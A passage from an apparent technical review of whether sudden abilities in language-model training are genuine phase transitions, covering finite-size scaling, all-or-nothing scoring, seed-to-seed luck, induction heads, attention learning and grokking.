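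Hong's losses suggest that "epoch" means a training step. The 2023 paper lists a training loss of 2.45 after 100 "epochs", 1.45 after 1,000 and 1.11 after 6,500. A hundred passes through the text would take about 12,000 steps, and a loss of 2.45 is far too high after that much training. Even a model with half as many layers and much smaller batches gets down to 1.88 on this text in 2,000 steps. If "epoch" means step, the transition also happened while the loss was falling fast, by a full unit between steps 100 and 1,000, so a smooth loss curve doesn't mean that little was changing.

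The final word length is also puzzling. Correct words averaged only 2.5 letters, although words in English text average about four and the model's own most frequent words at step 500 had three. The scoring probably explains part of this. A model that gets each letter right with probability 0.8 completes a two-letter word 64 per cent of the time but a six-letter word only 26 per cent of the time, so short words are over-represented among the correct ones. Splitting at punctuation also turns the endings of words like "love's" and "banish'd" into one-letter words that count as correct. By step 600 the model had learned to spell many short words, which is a new but modest ability and far from writing coherent English.

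### What physics requires of a phase transition

A steep curve is not enough to establish a phase transition. *Transformer-Based Characterization of Criticality in Directed Percolation* (2026) notes that, strictly speaking, no phase transition occurs in a finite system. The change happens over a range of values and becomes infinitely sharp only in the limit of infinite size. Physicists therefore measure the same system at several sizes and check whether the curves approach that limit, a method called finite-size scaling. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies this method to networks that store and retrieve patterns. As the networks grow, retrieval drops more steeply, and the curves for different sizes cross at nearly the same memory load.

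In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show what such a test involves for a transformer. Their networks learn addition on a clock face with a prime number of hours, from 53 to 251. The number of hours is the system size, and the share of all possible sums used in training is the control parameter. For the order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other, they used how concentrated the network's internal activity is in its five strongest directions. This concentration rises when the network develops an orderly way to represent the numbers.

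They trained 50 seeds under each of 130 conditions and let each run settle before measuring it. They then applied three checks:

1. The change in the order parameter should become sharper as the system grows. It did.
2. A statistic called the Binder cumulant should cross at one value of the control parameter for all sizes. If m is the order parameter and the angle brackets are averages over seeds, the cumulant is U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²). The curves crossed when the training set held about 39 per cent of the sums.
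3. The differences between seeds should peak near the transition, and this peak should keep growing with size. A merely steep change would level off. Continued growth fitted the data clearly better, and the advantage widened in a second round with primes up to 397.

Any of these checks could have failed. Bi and colleagues still couldn't establish what type of transition they had found, and they limit their claim to one kind of network on one task. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar finite-size analysis to 350 runs and also treats the size of the clock face as the size of the system.

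Another test is to look for hysteresis, which means that the point where a system switches states depends on the direction of change. It occurs in first-order transitions, where a system jumps between two stable states. For example, pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but ice melts at 0 °C. In a neural network, a researcher could slowly raise and then lower a training setting and see whether the behaviour switches at different values. First-order transitions should also show coexistence, meaning that close to the switching point, some runs would be in one state and some in the other, with few in between.

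Hong and Hong interpret their transition as first-order but report none of this evidence. They used one model size, and five seeds are too few to show two separate groups of runs. Their control parameter is training time, which only moves forward, so they could not test for hysteresis without varying something else. They also measured the model while it was still changing quickly. They name finite-size scaling as future work, but that will take more than training larger versions. Bi and colleagues argue that adding layers or parameters produces a different kind of system, not a larger version of the same one. They also reject measures of output, such as accuracy, as order parameters, which would rule out statistics of generated text.

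### A phase diagram from November 2026

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, do look inside the network. At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The points for one document form a cloud. Song and colleagues describe each cloud by two quantities:

u = |δ|² / √tr(C²)

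d = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

The vector δ runs from the average position of all other documents to the centre of this document's cloud. The matrix C describes the cloud's spread around its centre, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A high u means the document is easy to tell apart from the others. The second quantity, d, is the effective number of directions in which the cloud extends, so a cloud spread equally over 50 directions has a d of 50.

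Song and colleagues followed 96 long documents through eight trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and through 156 versions in which they replaced most of the parameters with random numbers. In the trained models, the documents settled in one small region, near u = 1.08 and d = 117. In most of the random versions, the documents drifted away, either towards clouds with very few directions or towards clouds that overlapped so much that the documents became indistinguishable. They call the small region the working phase and its surroundings the drifting phase.

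Song and colleagues then examined 19 checkpoints from one training run of Pythia-1.4B. At step 256, almost none of the measurements from the deeper layers were in the working phase, and at step 512 the vast majority were. Over the same interval, inertia, the degree to which a document's movement at one layer continues its movement at the previous one, fell from about 0.54 to about zero. They interpret this as a phase transition.

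Part of the result follows from how Song and colleagues drew the boundary. A position belongs to the working phase if trained models outnumber random ones among nearby measurements, after the two groups are weighted equally. A network that starts out random and ends up trained should therefore cross the boundary at some point, so the main finding is that it crossed within a few hundred steps. Position alone can also mislead. At step 0, before any training, 89 per cent of the deeper measurements already fell inside the working phase, and the researchers had to use the inertia to classify the network as drifting.

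The run has no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have taken five steps or all 256. A third quantity, the rate at which the paths of different documents draw together from layer to layer, rose from about zero without a jump. Song and colleagues also fitted the inertia as a weighted average of its values in the two phases, a rule that physicists use for mixtures such as ice and water. The fit is good, but nearly all the checkpoints are clearly in one phase or the other, so it hardly tests whether the phases ever coexist.

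Song and colleagues provide an internal quantity of the kind that Bi and colleagues ask for, but they don't provide finite-size scaling or a test for hysteresis. The regions occupied by trained and random networks overlap. Song and colleagues expect the overlap to shrink in deeper networks, which would be evidence from finite-size scaling, but they have not tested this. *Emergence of Memory-Dressed Collective Field Dynamics in Neural Systems* (2026) reports that public training checkpoints are too far apart to measure how sharply a quantity peaks at a transition. For Pythia-1.4B, repeating the first 512 steps and saving every one would fix this, and would take less than half a per cent of the original run.

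## Is the suddenness real or a product of measurement?

Saving every checkpoint would show exactly when a score changed, but not whether the model changed as abruptly as its score. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that all-or-nothing scoring could explain many of the sudden abilities reported in large models.

### All-or-nothing scores

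Their argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's average surprise at each correct token of an answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability p of getting a token right then rises smoothly too:

p = exp[−(N/c)^(−a)]

Here c and a are positive constants. Under exact-match scoring, an answer of k tokens earns a point only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the expected score is p^k, while the expected number of wrong tokens is k(1 − p). For answers of 20 tokens:

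| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose an answer has 20 steps and is marked correct only if every step is correct, with each step having the same independent chance of being correct. A model that improves from 0.70 to 0.90 per step makes two thirds fewer errors, but its score rises only from 0.08 to 12 per cent. Improving from 0.90 to 0.99 then raises the score to 82 per cent. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.08 per cent will get exactly zero on a 100-question test about 92 per cent of the time, so it will usually look like a model with no ability.

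Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. With an average per-token accuracy of 0.90, the exact-match score could be anything from zero, if every answer contains two wrong tokens, to 90 per cent, if all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found such dependence when models kept a running total over many turns. The models became more likely to make new mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier ones. The formula p^k is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve, but it can be far off for any particular score.

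### Rescoring GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores stayed flat and then shot up as the models grew. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, and the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored slightly above chance on exact match.

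That is good evidence that GPT-3's smaller versions had partial arithmetic ability, but weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly throughout, because there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

They then calculated an emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The score divides the total gain by the typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a task, the emergence score is 80/20, or 4. If they score 0, 1, 0, 1 and 80, it is 80/1, or 80. Of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five ever showed signs of emergence.

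In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, over 92 per cent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The second gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, since most jumps will appear under popular metrics whatever the cause. The researchers ran a more direct check on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Its jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

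Finally, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. When small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs are made larger, their errors shrink steadily. But when the researchers counted the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every jump in the literature. The researchers say that large models may still have genuine emergent abilities.

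### Logarithmic and linear axes

The horizontal axis matters as well. Take their formula with a = 0.5, and choose c so that a model with 10 billion parameters has a surprise of 0.1 per token. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Parameters | Chance of getting each token right | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.37 | almost 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.73 | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 0.90 | 14% |
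| 100 billion | 0.97 | 53% |
| 1 trillion | 0.99 | 82% |

On a logarithmic axis the five models are equally spaced, and the curve is flat before it climbs. On a linear axis the first three models sit in the leftmost 1 per cent of the graph, so the flat part disappears. The curve rises steeply from the edge and then levels off, which looks more like diminishing returns than a breakthrough.

The formula also implies that longer answers move the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. In this example, answers 20 times as long move it by a factor of 400 in model size. Improvement on long answers looks more sudden than on short ones because the flat part of the curve for long answers falls within the range of sizes that researchers test.

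Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, defends the logarithmic axis in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He points out that developers scale models by multiplication. For example, the three PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. He also redrew one of the 2022 graphs on a linear axis and could still see a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The choice of axis for training time can make a change look more or less sudden. On a linear axis, the growth in correct vocabulary that Hong and Hong saw takes up a quarter of their run. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 600, it would take up only 7 per cent and look much sharper, so their linear axis did not exaggerate the change. But how sudden a change looks on a linear axis depends on where the graph ends. If the run had continued to step 6,500, the last point that Hong tested in 2023, the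 same growth would have taken up about 2 per cent of the graph.

### Why multiple-choice scores stay unpredictable

Abilities are often hard to forecast even with a continuous metric, meaning one that registers partial progress, so all-or-nothing scoring isn't the whole problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the models' results on each question tracked training compute.

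A model can be scored by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On a benchmark of school science questions, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for the options on offer, as multiple-choice scoring does, reduced that share to about 40 per cent. Scoring by accuracy lowered the correlations further.

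To forecast a model's multiple-choice score, a researcher has to forecast the probability of every wrong option as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.010 and each of three wrong options 0.005. The correct option gets 40 per cent of the total, and the model answers correctly. A larger model doubles the correct option's probability to 0.020 but raises one wrong option's to 0.030. The correct option's share falls to 33 per cent and the model answers wrongly, although it has become better at predicting the correct option. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the need to forecast the wrong options, because a shift in probability between two of them changes the answer only when one is close to overtaking the correct option.

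Switching to the Brier score, which also depends on the wrong options, did not restore the lost correlation. This qualifies the 2023 result for LaMDA, where the same score had removed the jumps, because a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate. The 2024 data also mixed finished models with checkpoints from partway through training and ranked both by compute, so they don't isolate either meaning of emergence.

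### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

One of Wei's two replies to the idea of a mirage is that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete in training, whose jumps get steadily higher but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Much reasoning is a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result, so the sharp rise is real for anyone who uses the model.

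Sinha and colleagues calculate how long such a chain can be if each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself. The model can complete about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps before its chance of getting the whole chain right falls to half. A model with p = 0.99 can complete about 69 steps and one with p = 0.999 about 693, though their scores on a benchmark of single steps would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

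Wei also replies that some jumps remain when the metric changes. When language models convert English into phonetic symbols, the curve of the loss on the correct answer bends sharply at a certain scale. On other BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise at the same model size as the strict metric.

A clearer case comes from a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt contained solved arithmetic problems whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by the problem 68 − 60. The model could either calculate 8 or continue the pattern with 4. It scored 81 per cent on this kind of problem after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks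 stayed stable throughout.

The swings remained when Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. If the choice of metric had created the swings, as in the mirages Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe, they should have faded. However, the tests deliberately set two strategies against each other, and a small change inside the network can shift the probabilities a lot when the strategies are almost equally strong. The output did change abruptly, but this doesn't prove that the network lost and regained the ability to subtract.

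### Success as a matter of chance

Both sides of this debate usually rely on one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead repeated the same training many times with different seeds. The sizes in the first three rows are estimates from the networks' widths and depths:

| Task | Parameters | Seeds per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
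| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 0.3 to 42 million | 200 | Runs split into high and low scores at most sizes |
| Counting over sequences of length 60 after training on up to 30 | 0.2 to 50 million | 250 | Runs split, but no one-layer network succeeded |
| Turning statements into questions | 9 to 19 million | 80 | Three layers: most near 70%. Six layers: most at 100%, some at 0% |
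| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 80 | Smaller model split, larger one consistently at or above chance |

In the addition task, the most common score across runs jumped from low to high at a certain model width, as in a typical graph of an emergent ability. The share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually over the same range of widths. So each run either learned to handle longer numbers or didn't, and the chance of learning rose gradually with width.

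One threshold was abrupt. No two-layer network succeeded, but some three-layer networks did, and Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Networks had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one network per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

The split also appears under continuous measures, so it is not a product of strict scoring. When Zhao and colleagues scored each addition by the model's loss on the token it predicted worst, the runs still formed two groups. The losses on the exam questions also formed two groups, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). The pretraining losses of the same models formed one smooth hump, so runs with similar pretraining losses can produce models with different abilities.

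The exam experiment is weaker evidence about large models than its size suggests. Training hundreds of such models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10 per cent exam questions in the mixture, some runs of the smaller model scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. Guessing among four options yields 25 per cent, so "success" mostly meant learning to reply with one of the options.

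Chance can also explain some curves that dip before they rise, a pattern Wei considers strong evidence of emergence. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. The dip occurred because runs had become less likely to succeed. Among successful runs alone, accuracy rose throughout.

### One run per size

Suppose that five models of increasing size have a 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 per cent chance of learning a task, and that a model scores 90 if it learns and zero if it doesn't. Averaged over many seeds, the scores rise steadily with size, from 4.5 to 18, 45, 72 and 85.5. With only one training run per size, the two most likely results are 0, 0, 0, 90, 90 and 0, 0, 90, 90, 90, each with a probability of 29 per cent. Altogether, the chance of a single step from zero to 90 is 72 per cent. There is a 27 per cent chance that some model fails at what a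 smaller one has learned, and a 1 per cent chance that all five score the same.

Training the middle-sized model several times would expose the illusion. With five runs, the chance that all succeed or all fail is only 6 per cent. But König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that frontier models are now so large that developers can train them only once. An emergent ability is defined as one that smaller models lack, but if Zhao and colleagues are right, a few smaller models may already have it by chance.

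Luck matters more when the test is narrower. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes on standard benchmarks. Total scores were very similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, both of which had sudden loss spikes during training. But the runs often disagreed on individual questions, with agreement only about halfway between chance and perfect (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5).

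A broad benchmark score can hide how much luck affects individual skills. If the benchmark tests 100 unrelated skills and a model has an even chance of learning each, about 95 per cent of runs will score between 40 and 60. Independent luck of this sort could not make the whole score jump. That would require something all the questions share, such as the answer format in the exam experiment. Luck also matters less once a model is well above the threshold. In the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues tested, for example, all ten seeds learned a simple repetition task at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

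### Which jumps remain

GPT-3's arithmetic is no longer good evidence of an abrupt change inside large models, though only the larger versions could add reliably. PaLM's gain on word meaning is harder to judge. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could not rescore it because PaLM was private, and with one training run at each size, the gain could also be due to chance.

All-or-nothing scoring could also help explain the burst of open problems that OpenAI's models solved, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. If a proof takes 200 steps and the error rate per step falls from 2 to 1 per cent, the chance of a flawless proof rises from 2 to 13 per cent. Models that check and repair their own work don't follow this calculation exactly, but a modest gain in reliability could still bring many new solutions at once.

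Scoring explains less of the suddenness in small models. Most of Hong and Hong's correct words were only a few letters long, and raising the accuracy per letter from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the accuracy on a three-letter word from 73 to 97 per cent, a much smaller rise than for a 20-token answer. Luck is also an unlikely cause, since the results agreed across all five seeds. The main weakness of their evidence is still that rising accuracy itself affects dispersion.

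The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia are the hardest to dismiss as products of measurement. The researchers measured the probability of a single correct token, so errors could not multiply over a long answer, and the score had no cutoff. That probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

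## What makes an ability appear suddenly during training?

When neither scoring nor luck explains a jump, something inside the network must have changed quickly. Researchers have traced several such changes to attention heads. The best-studied of these changes requires two heads to form together.

### Induction heads

Suppose a model is reading a story about the Dursleys, a name that its tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" appears again, the model could predict "urs" by finding the first "D" and copying the token that followed it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. It works for any repeated sequence, even one made of random tokens.

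In a standard transformer, a single head can't do this alone. A head finds a position by comparing the current token with the information at earlier positions. The position it needs holds "urs", which has nothing in common with "D". So two heads in different layers have to divide the work:

1. A previous-token head in a lower layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "urs" now also carries the information "preceded by D".
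2. The induction head in a higher layer searches for a position preceded by "D" and raises the probability of the token there, "urs".

Neither head helps much without the other, so the pair can form suddenly. Suppose each head has a strength between 0 and 1, and the benefit to prediction is the product of the two. When both strengths are 0.01, raising one of them by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the benefit. When both are 0.5, the same increase adds 0.005, or 50 times as much. Training strengthens whatever improves prediction, so each head's growth speeds up the other's. If both strengths grow by a constant percentage per step, they take as long to go from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 1. The benefit rises by about 0.01 in the first period and by 0.99 in the second.

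Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much each model gained from more preceding text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token from its loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the right token gets about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. The jump never appeared in one-layer models, which lack the lower-layer head that an induction head depends on.

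During the change, the training loss briefly fell more steeply than just before, leaving a bump in a curve that otherwise steadily flattened. Individual predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of Mrs Potter, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

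Two experiments tested whether induction heads cause the gain. In one, Olsson and colleagues redesigned the heads so that each could mix information from a position with information from the one before, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This supports the two-part explanation, because the jump came sooner when only one part had to form. In the other experiment, they switched off individual heads in small models. In models with only attention layers, almost all the gain from longer text came from induction heads. Most transformers also contain layers called MLPs, which process each position separately and make the effect of switching off a head harder to interpret.

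The jump appeared in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but the evidence for its cause gets weaker with size. Olsson and colleagues graded it themselves:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They provide some of the gain | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They provide most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

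"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no tests of switching off heads in the series of models that reached 13 billion parameters. Each model in that series also had only about 15 snapshots, most of them taken at twice the training step of the one before. The jump falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a window about as wide as one gap between snapshots, so its abruptness is much better established in the small models, which had a snapshot every 50 steps. In the small models, the learning rate was still rising for part of the window, which might explain the jump, but one-layer models on the same schedule showed none. A more serious alternative, which the paper itself raises, is that the models learn at this point to combine layers in general, and induction heads are only one result.

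### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause of the abrupt jumps in their Pythia runs, which covered models of 14 to 410 million parameters. The jumps occurred in four tasks. The models had to finish copying a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people in a sentence, John or Mary, was receiving something. To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one before it:

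1. They ran the later checkpoint on a text and recorded where each head directed its attention.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text but forced one head to use the later pattern. Everything else stayed the same.
3. After trying every head in this way, they picked the 16 that raised the probability of the right token most and replaced all 16 patterns at once.

This made the ability appear in the earlier checkpoint and recovered most of the difference in probability. The rest of the earlier network must therefore already have been largely able to use the right information once the heads supplied it. For string copying, the important heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, the pair that Olsson and colleagues describe. Both had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. In the task with two names, one head moved most of its attention from John to Mary.

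The test somewhat favours the 16 heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the same text. In the largest model they had roughly 120 to 270 heads to choose from, depending on the run. When they repeated the search with other strings to copy, two sets of 16 shared on average 23 per cent of the heads that appeared in either, compared with 5 per cent by chance. So different examples of the task rely partly on the same heads. The model also learned different examples at different steps, so an average score over many examples would rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them.

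The transplant makes an ability appear only one checkpoint earlier, which is at most 1,000 steps. It shows that attention was the last missing part, but a much earlier checkpoint might lack other parts too. Baherwani and colleagues also point out that their tasks are elementary.

### Why some patterns are hard to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the same researchers designed tasks that have one. In the linear-map task, a model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three fixed positions in the input. It is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn from examples which three positions determine each new bit.

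A model that uses only two of the three relevant bits is still correct only half the time, because the third bit is random and reverses the answer whenever it is 1. The training signal is therefore weak until attention to all three positions has begun to grow.

In a one-layer transformer with eight heads, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each drop came when the model learned one of the new bits. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from attending almost evenly across positions to attending to the correct ones. Models trained with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

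To check that attention was the obstacle, Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. Learning became smooth and almost immediate. With eight relevant bits instead of three, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with it finished in under 1,000. Once the network attends to the right positions, it can easily work out whether a number is odd.

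They then varied the length of the input and the sparsity of the pattern, meaning the share of positions that matter. The number of possible sets of positions gives a rough idea of why this affects difficulty:

| Input bits | Relevant bits | Possible sets | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | 16 | about 601 million | not learned |
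| 32 | 1 | 32 | learned |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | learned |

Patterns that depend on a medium number of bits are the hardest to learn, and longer inputs make most patterns harder. The number of possible sets of bits can't fully explain this. There are fewer ways to choose two bits out of 32 (496) than three out of 16 (560), yet on 32-bit inputs the models almost always failed unless just one bit or every bit mattered.

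A second task isolates the effect of length. The model is given a row of coloured cells and must predict the next row, in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. This dependence is the same at every row length, but longer rows multiplied the time before the loss began to fall, and with 512 cells per row no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus for attending to the right cells, the loss began to fall after about 100 steps at every length. The number of possible colouring rules had little effect on this time, so the delay came from learning where to attend rather than from learning the rules.

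Models with more heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads make an early success more likely. This could explain why larger Pythia models acquired abilities sooner and, as Zhao and colleagues found for other tasks, in more of their runs. But larger models don't always do better. On the linear-map task, models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a one-layer model succeeded. These tasks also differ from what an induction head does, because their correct positions are fixed in advance, while an induction head must find a different position in each text.

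### A theory of the copying step

A pattern can also appear abruptly when its usefulness doesn't depend on another head. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a network with a single attention head, trained only to output the previous token at every position. This task is the first half of the induction mechanism.

Their theory uses Bayesian inference to determine which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a prior preference for small parameters. To copy, the head must concentrate its attention on one position, which requires larger parameters that the prior penalizes. Spreading attention evenly avoids this penalty but leads to poor predictions. With few training examples, the preference for small parameters dominates, but prediction errors count for more as the number of examples grows.

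Standard transformers use a function called softmax to turn attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. For this kind of attention, the theory yields two solutions, one that spreads attention nearly evenly and one that copies. Mixtures of the two are less probable than either. At about 300 training sequences, the most probable solution jumps from nearly even attention to copying. This is a first-order transition, the kind that Hong and Hong claimed for their model.

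Lavie and colleagues also analysed linear attention, a simplified version without softmax. With linear attention, the head first learns to attend to all positions equally and then shifts gradually towards copying. Networks trained in the usual way behaved as the theory predicts in both cases. The same task can therefore produce a jump or a gradual change, depending on how the network computes attention.

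For softmax, the theory predicts that the amount of data needed grows roughly as:

P ∝ L × (ln L)²

P is the number of training sequences and L is their length. Doubling L from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples P. This agrees with the experiments on longer rows, although those measured training steps rather than the number of different examples.

Lavie and colleagues give a formula that predicts roughly where the jump will come from the sequence length, vocabulary size and training settings, although they conclude that the jump comes without warning because nothing observable changes before it. The formula makes forecasting possible for this artificial task, but nobody has an equivalent for natural text. The theory also assumes a very wide network with one layer and one attention head, trained on random tokens. It describes a jump between networks trained separately on different amounts of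 data, so it explains a jump within one run only if further training steps have the same effect as additional data.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network begins to answer new examples correctly long after it has memorised its training examples. Measurable changes occur before this jump. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on small tasks such as adding numbers on a clock face.

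Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered these correctly, but it began to answer the remaining 70 per cent correctly only after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

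The finished network treats each number as a rotation. To add a and b, it combines the two rotations, then compares the result with each possible answer c by computing:

cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the speed of rotation. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single value of w, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds up cosines for five values of w, which all reach 1 only at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of these five components from the output, the loss rose considerably, and when they removed everything else, the predictions improved slightly.

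Once they knew the solution, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five components from the output and measured the loss on the training sums. If the network had only memorised those sums, this would make little difference, but if it had begun to use the rotations, the loss would rise. They also measured how well the network did with the five components alone. Training fell into three stages:

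| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rotations gradually take over from memorised answers | still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remains of memorisation disappear | falls suddenly |

The network therefore built most of its general method while it still performed poorly on new sums. Its performance improved suddenly when it lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method.

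The network sheds them because of weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks parameters towards zero. Once the network gets all the training sums right, fitting them better brings little benefit, and weight decay favours whichever solution works with smaller parameters, which is the rotations rather than a memorised list. With weaker weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or a similar penalty it did not happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes grokking as a competition between the two solutions. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when further training uses too few examples.

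The amount of data matters for the same reason. Memorising a longer list takes larger parameters, while the general method stays the same size. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that early explanations focused on a critical dataset size. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough sums, the delay disappeared, and the losses on training sums and new sums fell together, though still sharply. Grokking's long delay depends on a small, repeated dataset and a penalty on large parameters, but the steep fall does not.

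This weakens Hong and Hong's comparison of their transition to grokking. By step 250 their model had not fitted its training examples, so it had no complete memorised solution for a general one to replace. Baherwani and colleagues draw the same distinction between the sudden drop in training loss in their experiments and grokking, where the sudden change comes after the training loss has settled.

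Hidden progress also can't be used to predict when a jump will come. Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after reverse-engineering the trained network, and the measures apply only to this kind of task. They had no general rule for when the visible change would begin.

### Many jumps in one smooth curve

If abilities form suddenly, it is not obvious why a language model's overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps. They make three assumptions:

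1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks.
2. Models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which predictions need a skill follows a power law. The skill ranked k in frequency has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose each prediction depends on one skill and has an average loss of b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. For a model with the n most frequent skills, the loss is then:

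L(n) = a + (b − a) × (share of predictions that need a missing skill)

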